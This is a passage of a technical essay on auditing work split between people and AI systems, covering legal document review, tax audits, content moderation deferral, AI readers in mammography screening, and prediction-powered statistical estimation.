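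Suppose people read 20,000 of 100,000 documents and find 9,200 responsive ones. They then sample 400 of the 80,000 unread documents and find four more. The estimated elusion rate, the share of unread documents that are responsive, is 1%, or 800 documents. Recall, the share of all responsive documents that the process found, would be 9,200 of 10,000, or 92%. But with only four responsive documents in the sample, the true elusion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%, so recall could be anywhere from 82% to 98%.

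A low elusion rate may also be weak evidence that the software works well. If only 1% of the whole collection is responsive, documents discarded at random would have an elusion rate of about 1% too.

The example also assumes that people correctly judged every document they read. If they had wrongly marked 1,000 responsive documents as irrelevant, recall would be 84% instead of 92%, and the elusion sample would not reveal the error. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall for TAR 2.0, a widely used form of the technology. It recommends also sampling the documents that people read, whether or not they marked them responsive, which in legal review is equivalent to auditing kept items as well as delegated ones.

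The rarity of responsive documents is a constant difficulty in this work. JD Supra describes a sample of 383 documents from a collection of 100,000. Of these, 123 were responsive, so lawyers could estimate that 27% to 37% of the collection was responsive. If only 1% had been responsive, the same sample would have contained about four responsive documents, too few to estimate what share of them the software would find. ACEDS gives this difficulty as one reason elusion tests are supplementing or replacing samples of the whole collection.

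The software partly determines which sample is used. According to Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, users can set the sample size from a confidence level and a margin of error, or fix the number of documents. A fixed sample is drawn only from the discard pile if the user asks for elusion alone, and from the whole project if the user also asks for recall. Grossman noted in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* that, as of January 2021, no recognised body had set standards for this technology or certified ways to validate it. The Future Society & IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) has since offered guidance on validating steps that exclude documents and on choosing sample sizes.

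### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs random audits for research and separate operational audits that target tax returns that look likely to under-report. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the research audits cover a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, though the number had been falling. The IRS uses them to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which it had put at $441 billion.

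The IRS uses random audits, not targeted ones, to estimate the part of the tax gap due to misreported individual income. The random audits also provide the training data for one of the models used to choose targets, so cutting them would eventually weaken the targeting too. But they are expensive and intrusive. Auditors examine each return almost line by line, and many of the taxpayers they burden have done nothing wrong.

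Henderson and colleagues asked whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They took random audits from 2006 to 2014, treated them as the whole population, and simulated an agency that could choose 600 returns a year. A model predicted how much extra tax auditing each return would find. Their new method sorts returns into bins by predicted amount and draws more often from the riskier bins, with an option to guarantee every bin a minimum chance. It gives each audited return a weight based on its chance of selection.

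| Choice of returns and estimate of the average | Extra tax found | Bias of estimate | Standard deviation | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions, model's estimate | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Some random, the rest highest predictions, model's estimate | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
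| Higher chance for riskier returns, weighted estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The weighted method found more than three times as much tax as random selection and still gave an unbiased estimate of the average. The random-only estimates are also unbiased in theory, and their small measured biases come from chance. But judging by the standard deviations, the weighted method's 600 audits estimated the average only about as precisely as 215 random audits would have.

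The estimate in the third row would typically miss by about 10%, counting both bias and spread, compared with 25% for the weighted method and 15% for a fully random sample. This challenges the paper's preference for unbiased methods. Henderson and colleagues call such estimates unacceptable for many public uses because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small, and in 2018 guidance the US government asked agencies for statistically valid figures. A company auditing its own support tickets might reasonably accept a small bias in return for a much steadier estimate, but it would need some random audits to measure that bias.

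### Scarce reviewers in content moderation

On social media platforms, the people who could audit the AI are already busy reviewing the posts it passes to them. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month per reviewer. Reviewers' decisions are also the model's training labels, so it gets no labels for posts that nobody reviews.

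Sending reviewers the posts on which their judgment adds most can go wrong, as Lykouris and Weng show with an example of two kinds of post. Text posts have a 50% chance of being harmful, and videos have a 95% chance. Text posts also stay in circulation much longer, so a correct decision about one matters more. The algorithm they test uses optimistic estimates of a review's benefit when it has little data, but it counts only the benefit for the post being reviewed. Reviewers always take posts from the longer queue, which is always the text queue, so they never review videos.

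As a result, no reviewer ever sees a video. The model has no labels for videos, starts with a neutral estimate of their harm, and leaves all of them online. In a simulation with about 38,000 videos, reviewers saw none. A few labels would have been enough to teach the model to remove videos by default.

Lykouris and Weng add a second queue for kinds of post that the model can't yet classify confidently. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, but it holds at most one at a time, so it can't use up their capacity. The number of posts that enter it grows only logarithmically with how long the system runs.

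Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, find a similar trap when a language model answers some questions and refers others to experts. The system measures confidence by how many of the model's 20 attempts agree, and must learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level. Only referred questions get a label, which arrives after an expert has worked through the queue.

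A model might be right 60% of the time at some confidence level, while referral is worthwhile whenever accuracy is below 75%. If the system estimates the model's accuracy from five expert reviews, there is a 34% chance that at least four of the five answers were right, which would put the estimate above 75%. The system would then stop referring such questions and get no new labels to correct the estimate. An estimate that is too low does less damage, because the system keeps referring questions and the new labels correct it.

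In simulations with 100,000 medical exam questions, a system that used average accuracy so far had an excess loss of about 2,240 over the best possible policy, compared with 100 for one that used a cautious lower limit. (One wrong answer counts as a loss of 1.) The first system's results depended heavily on luck. In 100 runs on a set of mathematics problems with a smaller model, its excess loss ranged from 11 to 10,658 and was usually highest when it referred few questions. The cautious system avoids this by referring questions until it has good evidence that it can stop, but this takes up expert time and lengthens the queue.

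Both remedies add reviews where the model is uncertain, which takes less reviewing than random auditing but doesn't estimate how often the whole system is wrong. A company can get much of both benefits, less reviewing and an estimate of the overall error rate, by choosing items at random within each group. Suppose the delegated items in the running example are one week's work and reviewers have time to check 200. The next table uses the stratified audit's split of 30 easy and 60 hard misallocated items.

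| Weekly reviews | Misallocated items found | What the reviews can estimate |
|---|---:|---|
| 200 hard | 40 | Hard items only |
| 180 hard, 20 easy | 37 | All delegated items, margin of 6 points |
| 200 from all delegated items | 15 | All delegated items, margin of 3.7 points |

Moving 20 reviews to easy items means finding three fewer misallocated items a week. After ten weeks, the margin would be about 2 points if nothing changed.

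### When the model or the work changes

An audit describes one version of the model, working on one period's items with the people employed at the time, and these usually change. The moderation and language-model studies both assume that the accuracy they estimate stays fixed, and Lykouris and Weng leave changing conditions to later work. Under either remedy, the extra reviews of a group can stop once the system's uncertainty about it is low. If the model later mistook a new kind of harmful video for an old harmless kind, the system might collect no labels that could reveal the change.

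Continuous sampling avoids this by giving every finished item some chance of an audit for as long as the AI is in use. A company might audit 50 delegated items a week instead of 600 once a year. Suppose a model update doubles the share of delegated items that are misallocated, from 7.5% to 15%. A weekly audit would then typically find seven or eight misallocated items instead of about four, a difference that could easily be chance. Comparing the four weeks before the update with the four weeks after would detect the change about two times in three, and comparing eight weeks with eight would do so about nine times in ten.

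Smaller changes take much longer to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7.5% to 9.5%, the company would need about 3,000 audited items from before the change and 3,000 from after it. Each set would take more than a year to collect. Averaging over a long period makes the estimate more precise but mixes results from different conditions. Recording the model version with each audited item lets the evaluator start a new average at each update, but a gradual shift in what customers ask has no specific date at which to start one.

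Delayed results make the problem worse. In the tax simulation, audit results arrived a year late, so the agency chose its 2008 audits using information from 2006.

When the model is updated, the company can check it faster by running the new version on items it has already audited and comparing the answers with the old version's. Using the same items removes the noise from drawing different ones, and where the existing reference answers can be used to score the new output, the check takes no more of reviewers' time. But it can't detect a change in the incoming work, or in the skill of people who now get less practice, so the company still needs to audit new random items each week.

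## Getting both parties' answers on the same item

Double annotation means getting independent answers from both parties on the same item, as is done for a sample of items in an audit. Some organisations already collect two answers routinely. In much of Europe, for example, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, so researchers can add an AI as a further reader and compare all three readings of the same images.

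Trials and weighted logs, however large, can't replace getting both parties' answers on the same item, because each party's average accuracy doesn't show how often one succeeds where the other fails.

### The limits that averages set

On the delegated items, let h be the person's accuracy and a the AI's. The share that only the person gets right is h minus the share that both get right. That overlap can't be larger than the smaller of h and a. If the two rates add up to more than 100%, some successes must coincide, so the overlap is at least h + a − 1. Therefore

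max(0, h − a) ≤ share that only the person gets right ≤ min(h, 1 − a)

In the running example, the person and the AI would each get 87.5% of the 1,200 delegated items right. The share that only the person gets right could be anywhere from zero, if the two fail on the same 150 items, to 12.5%, if they never fail on the same item. For kept items, the relevant share is the one that only the AI gets right, and the limits are again 0 and 150 items. So even if we knew both parties' average accuracy exactly, the total number of misallocated items could be anywhere from 0 to 300. Recording item difficulty raises the lower limit to 50.

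| Items | AI right | Person right | Fewest misallocated | Most misallocated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delegated, easy (900) | 855 | 810 | 0 | 45 |
| Delegated, hard (300) | 195 | 240 | 45 | 105 |
| Kept, easy (100) | 95 | 90 | 5 | 10 |
| Kept, hard (700) | 455 | 560 | 0 | 140 |
| All (2,000) | 1,600 | 1,700 | 50 | 300 |

Heckman, Smith and Clements derived such limits for randomized experiments in 1997, according to *A triangular treatment effect model with random coefficients in the selection equation* (2011). *What's the Harm?* (2022) studies the share of people a treatment harms. It proves that calculating the limits separately for each combination of recorded features gives the narrowest range the data allow.

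The lower limit of 50 is also the number of extra items the team would get right if it sorted perfectly by difficulty, which would raise its accuracy from 85% to 87.5%. Averages can therefore show that a team is using recorded features poorly. But *What's the Harm?* proves that the lower limit is always zero for the best rule based on those features, so averages can never show that this rule misallocates anything. In the example, sorting perfectly by difficulty would still misallocate 90 items, and the averages would be consistent with any number from 0 to 250.

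Double annotation of all 2,000 items would find 140 misallocated items in the current allocation. An analyst who instead estimated the unobserved outcomes by assuming that the two parties' mistakes are unrelated among items of the same difficulty would get 225. This estimate is too high because the person and the AI often fail on the same items.

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compares an AI with radiologists on 454 cancers that appeared in the other breast of women who had already had breast cancer. Ultrasound, MRI and other methods revealed the cancers that the radiologists missed on the mammograms. The AI detected 271 of the 454 and the radiologists 243. From those totals alone, the number that only the radiologists detected could be anywhere from 0 to 183. If the two parties' mistakes were unrelated, it would be about 98. In fact,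 only the radiologists detected 38, only the AI detected 66, and neither detected 145. Since every case was a cancer, these counts can't show which party raised more false alarms.

### Answers that change from one attempt to the next

So far, this section has treated each party's result on an item as fixed. But many AI systems give different answers on different runs, and people aren't fully consistent either. Suppose each party has an 80% chance of getting any item right on any attempt. Out of 100 items, double annotation would find on average 16 that only the person got right and 16 that only the AI got right. An average of 16 items would count as misallocated whoever had handled them, but giving those items to the other party next time would not improve expected accuracy.

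The 16 are still a fair count of how often the other party would have succeeded where the chosen one failed, but only under two assumptions. The unchosen party's later answer must be as likely to be right as the one it would have given at the time. And for any given item, luck in one answer must be unrelated to luck in the other. For example, a faulty database might have misled anyone who handled a ticket on Monday. If an engineer then repaired it and the unchosen party answered correctly on Tuesday, the audit would report a misallocated item, although both parties would have failed on Monday.

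Repeated attempts at the same item, as in a replay, can separate luck from a lasting difference in ability. Because a person may remember her earlier answer, repeated human answers have to come from different people. They therefore show how people in general would do on the item.

### Keeping the second answer independent

Suppose the person answers the delegated items after seeing the AI's answers, and adopts the AI's answer on a third of the items where they would have disagreed. The number of items only she gets right falls from 90 to 60, as does the number only the AI gets right. The audit's estimate of the misallocated share then falls from 7.5% to 5%. The average gain from delegating would still be zero, so the evaluator could not detect the error from the averages.

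In the Dane County bail trial, seeing the formula's recommendation eliminated nearly a fifth of the judge's disagreements with it.

In double reading at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Records from hospitals that work this way contain two readings of every scan, but they probably understate how often two radiologists would disagree if they worked separately.

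The second answer should also come from someone who might have handled the item. If a company asks its best support agent to answer the audited tickets, it learns how well she would have handled them, but most of those tickets would have gone to her colleagues.

An agent may also perform differently in a test than in ordinary work. She may take less care, or she may do better with 20 minutes for each audited ticket than she would on a busy shift. Medical imaging researchers call this difference the laboratory effect.

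Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took steps to reduce it. They used mammograms from 45,602 women at two British screening centres, together with the decisions of the two people who had originally read each scan, and replaced the second person's reading with the output of an AI system from Google. At these centres, further readers settle disagreements in a process called arbitration, and one centre also arbitrates scans that both readers want to follow up. For the study, 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated the scans again, without affecting the women's care.

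Warren and colleagues repeated the arbitration for the human pairs as well as for the pairs that included the AI. The original screening had found 352 cancers, so it had recalled all 352 women for further tests. When the study's readers redid the arbitration, the human pairs' process recalled 326 of these women and the process with the AI recalled 325. If the study had used the original decisions for the human side, the AI process would have looked almost eight percentage points worse on these cancers. The 26 cancers that the human pairs' process missed in the repeat can't all be attributed to test conditions. The arbitrators may have been different people, and because the original process had caught all 352 cancers, a repeat could only do as well or worse.

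The mix of items can also affect how people work. Researchers often add extra cancers to test sets to save time, but a radiologist who expects cancer in half the images may read differently from one who expects it in one in 200. Warren and colleagues kept the proportions realistic, so 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrated cases had no cancer. A company can go further by putting audited tickets into the normal queue unmarked and withholding the second reply. Staff should know that some tickets are audited, but they needn't know which ones.

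### An AI as the third reader

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that ran at a Stockholm hospital from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists read each woman's mammogram without seeing each other's decision or the AI's. If either radiologist or the AI flagged the scan as abnormal, two radiologists who could see the AI's output discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Doctors took a biopsy if they still suspected cancer.

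*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same design in Germany with different software. In both studies the AI had read every scan, so the researchers could work out which cancers each party would have flagged alone.

| | Sweden | Germany |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women screened | 55,581 | 15,356 |
| Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists flagged | 227 | 92 |
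| Cancers that only the AI flagged | 19 | 10 |
| Cancers that only the radiologists flagged | 23 | 13 |
| AI's total divided by the two radiologists' total | 246 / 250 = 0.98 | 102 / 105 = 0.97 |

The totals are nearly equal in each country, but the two parties didn't find all the same cancers. The Swedish hospital would have missed 23 cancers that the radiologists flagged if it had delegated every scan to the AI, and 19 that the AI flagged if it had delegated none. A randomized trial like MASAI can't show which cancers one process would catch and the other would miss, because each woman goes through only one.

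Pairing the AI with one radiologist would have found 261 cancers in Sweden, 4% more than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). The comparison also depends on how many people the AI would replace. The average German radiologist flagged about 88 of the 115 cancers. The AI found 16% more than that, but 3% fewer than two radiologists.

Having both answers also lets researchers examine the kinds of items each party misses. All nine invasive cancers that only the German AI flagged were a type that usually grows slowly. Of the 13 it missed, four were triple-negative, an aggressive type. These numbers are too small to show a general pattern, but they are a reason not to treat the 10 cancers gained as nearly offsetting the 13 lost.

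### Checking only the items that someone flagged

Doctors can't take a biopsy from every woman with a clear mammogram, so nobody knows how many cancers all the readers missed. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, explain that this rules out unbiased estimates of each test's true-positive and false-positive rates. But if doctors check every case that either party flagged, the ratio of the two detection rates is still known:

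AI's rate / radiologists' rate = (AI's cancers / all cancers) / (radiologists' cancers / all cancers)

= AI's cancers / radiologists' cancers

The unknown total number of cancers drops out when the AI's detection rate is divided by the radiologists'. If there were another 50 cancers that none of the Swedish readers found, the AI detected 77% of the total and the radiologists 78%. If there were another 200, the rates were 52% and 53%. The ratio is 0.98 in both cases.

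Lehnen and colleagues report a sensitivity of 88.7% for the AI and 91.3% for the two radiologists. Both percentages are out of the 115 cancers that at least one of the three readers found, so the three combined score 100% by definition. In earlier years, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers. If the two radiologists in this study also found 70% of all cancers, there were about 150 cancers and the AI found 68% of them.

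The same principle can save evaluators a lot of work outside medicine. An item can be misallocated only if the two parties gave different answers, so an evaluator who has both answers needs reference answers only where they differ. If the running example consisted of yes-or-no questions, the parties would disagree on 380 of the 2,000 items. By checking those, the evaluator would find all 140 misallocated items and the person's five-point lead over the AI. The evaluator still couldn't work out the parties' individual accuracies of 85% and 80%, because they could both be right or both be wrong on each of the other 1,620 items.

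*Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* also describes a design that needs fewer second answers. Each person is randomly assigned to take one of the tests first, and only those who test positive take the other test and get a definitive diagnosis. Suppose radiologists also flag 80% of the cancers that the AI finds when it goes first, and the AI also flags 88% of the cancers that radiologists find when they go first. The cancers that both find are then 80% of the AI's total and 88% of the radiologists' total, so the AI finds 88 / 80, or 1.1, times as many cancers as the radiologists. This assumes that the order of the tests doesn't change their results.

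Estimating the rates themselves requires either an assumption or longer follow-up. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology*, a study of three tests for early signs of cervical cancer, verified only positive results and assumed that almost nobody with three negative results had the disease. A similar assumption would be risky for mammograms, because about 35% of the cancers in Warren and colleagues' data were flagged by neither the first reader nor the AI. Those data include cancers that appeared during 39 months of follow-up.

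With follow-up of that length, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reported that Google's AI detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader detected 43.7%. These rates depend on how long after the scan a cancer can appear and still count as missed, because some of the later cancers may not have been visible, or even present, at the time of the scan.

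### Settling the disagreements fairly

The cancellation above requires doctors to check everything that either party flagged, but ScreenTrustCAD only partly met this requirement. The readers flagged 6,002 women, and radiologists dismissed 4,286 of them after discussion, without further tests. If those radiologists trusted their colleagues' flags more than the AI's, the comparison would underestimate the AI's performance.

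A later analysis of 54,991 women from the trial suggests that this may have happened. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports these results:

| Who flagged the scan | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22.0% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25.0% |
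| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Radiologists recalled women a third as often when only the AI had flagged the scan as when only one radiologist had, but the women they recalled after an AI flag were six times as likely to have cancer. The radiologists probably demanded stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flag. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were reluctant to recall a woman whom two colleagues had already cleared, but acknowledge that signs only the AI notices may be harder for a radiologist to see.

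About 1,810 women whom only the AI had flagged were dismissed after discussion. If just five of them had cancer, and none of the women whom only radiologists had flagged was wrongly dismissed, the AI would have found more cancers than the two radiologists. The AI's flags were handled differently in the German discussions, where 17% of the women whom only the AI had flagged were recalled, and about 7% of those recalled had cancer. A comparison of two parties can therefore depend heavily on a third group of people who decide which flags to pursue.

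Warren and colleagues knew the later outcomes of women who weren't recalled. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together had flagged 34.0% of the cancers that doctors found at the next screening round, compared with 12.8% for the two human readers. After arbitration, the shares were 8.1% and 5.5%, so most of the AI's early flags didn't lead to a recall. The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, but also rightly overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 mistaken ones. They knew which opinion came from the AI, because its marks appeared on the image while the human reader's opinion was on paper.

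Some of the 93 were only loosely correct. In 36 of the 84 cases where researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place. If the AI must also mark the right place, its detection rate for cancers that appeared between screening rounds falls from 27% to 16%. An evaluator who scores only the final yes or no would give the AI credit for alarms that marked the wrong place. The same problem can arise with a support ticket if the AI recommends the right refund for the wrong reason.

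An adjudicator who doesn't know which party gave which answer can't deliberately favour either one. The evaluator should put both answers in the same format, since an AI's style can reveal which answer is its own, and show them in random order. Knowing the outcome can also affect an adjudicator's judgment. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that radiologists looking back at Swiss mammograms judged 31.1% of the cancers found between screening rounds to have been potentially missed. It notes that such figures vary significantly with whether the reviewers are blinded or fully informed. Someone who knows where a tumour later appeared can easily see a warning sign that no one could reasonably have acted on at the time.

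### Disagreement without a reference answer

For some items nobody can supply a reference answer. If only one answer can be right, a disagreement still shows that at least one party erred, but not which. (In rating tasks with several acceptable answers, it may not show even that.)

How often the parties disagree can still limit how much the allocation matters. In the yes-or-no version of the running example, they disagree on 19% of items, so their accuracies can't differ by more than 19 percentage points, and no more than 19% of items can be misallocated. By comparison, an ordinary log leaves a 100-point range for the AI's lead, even though it includes scores. If the two parties agree on 98% of some kind of ticket, reassigning those tickets can change accuracy on them by at most two points, though both parties could still be wrong about many of them.

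A third opinion can break the tie when the two parties disagree. With three answers, an evaluator can take the majority answer as the reference or use latent class analysis, which estimates each party's accuracy statistically from the pattern of agreement. *The estimation of sensitivity and specificity in colorectal cancer screening methods* applies this analysis to three bowel cancer tests where people who tested negative had no definitive diagnosis.

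The simplest version assumes that each party's mistakes are unrelated to the others' and equally likely in either direction. For any two parties with accuracies p and q,

agreement rate − disagreement rate = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

Three parties make three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies.

But mistakes are often related. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* notes that the results of two readers who examine the same images are likely to be highly correlated. Suppose the evaluator adds a second person who learned the job with the first and is also right 85% of the time. The two people agree on 90% of items, and each agrees with the AI on 81%.

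| | True accuracy | Majority answer as reference | Latent class estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each person | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| AI | 80% | 86% | 85% |

Both methods make everyone look more accurate than they are, and both roughly double the people's lead over the AI. When the two people make the same mistake, the majority method treats their answer as correct, and the latent class model treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. A third language model trained on similar data could bias the result towards the AI in the same way. The evaluator would therefore do better to break ties with a different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory test or a call to the customer, than with another colleague or model.

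## Combining a small audit with a large log

Collecting people's answers is the expensive part of an audit. The log costs much less, and it often contains a score for every answer the AI gave. An evaluator can combine the two by using the audit's random sample to make the estimate valid, meaning right on average and with an accurate margin of error, and using the log, or a model trained on it, only to reduce noise.

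### Predicting every item and correcting on the audited ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this principle into a general method. Suppose a model predicts, for every delegated item, whether the person would have got it right. With f for the prediction and H for the person's actual result,

person's accuracy = (average of f over all delegated items) + (average of H − f over audited items)

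The first term uses the whole log but may be biased. The second term measures that bias on the audited items and removes it.

In the running example, the person was right on 81.25% of the items she kept. An analyst might naively predict the same rate for the delegated items, but the person would actually be right on 87.5% of them. In a random audit of those items, her accuracy would on average be 6.25 points higher than predicted. Adding this difference to 81.25% gives the correct 87.5%, so the audit corrects the bias from the confounded log.

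The method works for any predictor because the audited items are a random sample of the delegated ones. The average prediction is therefore the same in both groups, apart from sampling error, so it cancels out of the formula and leaves the person's average result. This is the doubly robust estimator again, with the propensity replaced by the chance of an audit, which the evaluator knows exactly. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

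The audit still has to cover the same work as the log, and the predictor can't be trained on the audited answers it is tested on. An evaluator who wants to train on the audited answers can split them into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.

### What a bad predictor costs

A bad predictor makes the estimate noisier. With n audited items and N items in the log, the 95% margin is

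1.96 × √(variance of (H − f) / n + variance of f / N)

When the log is much larger than the audit, only the first term matters, so the margin depends on how much the prediction errors vary from item to item. The next table shows this for an audit of 200 delegated items from a long stream of work like the running example.

| Prediction of the person's result | Average prediction | Average correction | 95% margin |
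|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (audit alone) | – | – | 4.6 points |
| 81.25% for every item | 81.25% | +6.25 points | 4.6 points |
| Coin toss | 50% | +37.5 points | 8.3 points |
| Same as the AI's result | 87.5% | 0 points | 5.4 points |
| AI's result multiplied by 0.31 | 27.5% | +60 points | 4.4 points |

All five methods, even the coin toss, give 87.5% on average. But predicting that the person succeeds exactly when the AI does is worse than ignoring the log, even though that prediction is right on 85% of items.

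*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this problem by multiplying every prediction by a number, λ, chosen to minimise the variance. If λ is 0, the log has no influence, and if λ is 1, the predictions count in full. The estimate remains valid for any fixed λ because the multiplied predictions are another set of predictions. The best value here is 0.31, shown in the last row.

That row is still only slightly better than the audit alone. The person and the AI are both right on 80% of the delegated items, compared with the 76.6% we would expect if their results were unrelated, which gives a correlation of about 0.31. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that with a large log, good predictions reduce the number of labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation. Here that is about 10%, so an evaluator could audit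 180 items instead of 200. A correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve the number.

Chen and colleagues show that when both the outcome and the prediction are yes or no, no other method can get more precision from the same predictions in large samples. Better predictions would help, but predicting from difficulty as well as the AI's result would raise the saving only from 9.9% to 10.1%.

The log is more useful for estimating the average gain from delegation. Comparing the two parties on the 200 audited items alone gives a margin of error of 5.4 points. But the log already contains the AI's accuracy across all delegated items, so the evaluator only needs to estimate the person's. Subtracting the estimate in the last row from the AI's 87.5% gives a margin of error of 4.4 points, which would take about 300 audited items without the log.

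Tuning λ also adds a little error, because the evaluator has to estimate the best value from the audit. *PPI++* guarantees intervals that improve on using the labels alone, but only in large samples. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that predictions help only above a minimum sample size, and that if they are unrelated to the outcome, the tuned estimate is always worse than the plain average. For a correlation of 0.31, the minimum is about a dozen items under the usual formula for normally distributed data. An audit of 200 items is well above that, but dividing it among 20 kinds of ticket leaves an average of 10 items for each, just below the minimum.

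### When marking the answers is the expensive part

Sometimes the evaluator has both parties' answers but needs people to mark them, and may use an AI judge instead. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that if the judge favours long answers and there are no unbiased human labels, judging more answers makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

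Suppose an AI judge marks all 1,200 delegated answers. It passes 1,020 of the 1,050 right answers and 90 of the 150 wrong ones. The judge is correct on 90% of the items, but it puts the accuracy of the delegated answers at 92.5% instead of 87.5%. If people marked a random sample of the answers, the evaluator could estimate the five-point error and subtract it.

The judge is correct 90% of the time but would reduce the human marking by only about 22%. Most of the AI's answers are right, so a judge that passed every answer would be correct 87.5% of the time and save no marking. Before relying on a judge, the evaluator should therefore check how well its marks correlate with human marks, as well as how often they agree.

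### Auditing where the predictions are uncertain

The evaluator can also use predictions to decide which items to audit. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each item its own chance of being labelled, with a higher chance where the model is likely to be wrong. With π for that chance, the estimate is the average over all items of

f + (H − f) / π if the item is audited, and f if it is not

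Dividing by π keeps the estimate valid, as the weights do in a stratified audit. If every item has the same chance of being labelled, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference. In experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, Zrnic and Candès found that they could use over 80% fewer labels than a method without predictions would need.

The saving is much smaller in the running example. The person would get 91% of items right where the AI succeeded and 60% where it failed, so her result is harder to predict on the AI's failures. The best plan for 200 audits checks 40 of the 150 failures and 160 of the 1,050 successes. This lowers the margin for her accuracy from 4.4 to 4.2 points. Zrnic and Candès first describe a simpler rule, which makes the chance of an audit proportional to the expected size of the error. That rule would check about 61 failures, which is too many, and would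 be no more precise than a uniform audit.

Choosing where to audit helps far more if the evaluator wants the share of misallocated items. A delegated item can be misallocated only if the AI got it wrong. If the log correctly records which answers were wrong, the evaluator therefore doesn't need to audit any of the AI's successes:

misallocated share = share the AI got wrong × person's success rate on those items

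In the example, this is 12.5% × 60%, or 7.5%. In a long stream of work, auditing 200 of the AI's failures would estimate that share to within about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for a random audit of the same size.

This depends heavily on where the log's scores come from. If they come from a patchy source such as customer complaints, the evaluator should also audit some recorded successes.

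The same protection is useful whenever a model chooses which items to audit. If the model is confident about an item and gives it a 1% chance of an audit, a mistake found there counts a hundred times in the estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy and the intervals wide. Setting a minimum audit chance for every item limits this noise.

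Audits may also be uneven for practical reasons. For example, checking everything from a few randomly chosen shifts can be easier than checking a few items from every shift. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) provides valid confidence intervals for weighted, stratified and clustered samples, whatever the quality of the predictions.

Another method is to choose the most informative items without any randomness. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) request feedback on the past prompts that would most help a router learn which language model to use. This can train a good router with little feedback, but the prompts have no known chance of selection. An evaluator therefore can't weight them to estimate average accuracy and has to trust the router's statistical model instead.

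### A log, a small experiment and replayed outputs

Jin and Syrgkanis study how to combine data when users choose among several language models. The log is confounded because a reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for short summaries and then rate its summaries highly.

They combine three sources: the log, a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, and replays of each model on stored inputs. Replay shows what each model would have written, and the experiment shows how users in general would score it. Their theorem proves that these two sources are enough to identify each model's value. For a model a and an input x,

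value of a on x = average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that a produces when replayed on x

where r(x, m) is the average score that users in the experiment would give output m on input x. Averaging over inputs then gives the model's overall value.

The proof first shows that the experiment's scores are fair. Random assignment stops users from selecting the models they favour, so the people who score an output are typical of all users with that input. Their average score therefore applies equally to outputs from replay. The proof doesn't use the log, so the result holds however badly the log is confounded.

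The theorem requires five assumptions:

- The experiment assigns models at random.
- Replay produces the same kinds of output as real use, and the experiment includes outputs of those kinds.
- The log and the experiment measure the same outcome, and the same user would score the same output in the same way in either setting or in later use.
- A user's unrecorded traits don't affect the output once the input and the model are fixed.
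- The inputs in the experiment are typical of those the evaluator cares about.

The fourth assumption limits the method to a single round of generation, because in a longer conversation the user's traits would affect the later messages. The method also assumes that the choice of model affects the score only through the output. This could fail when comparing a person with an AI, because a customer may rate the same reply more highly if she believes a person wrote it. A person also can't be replayed, so the design still requires human answers.

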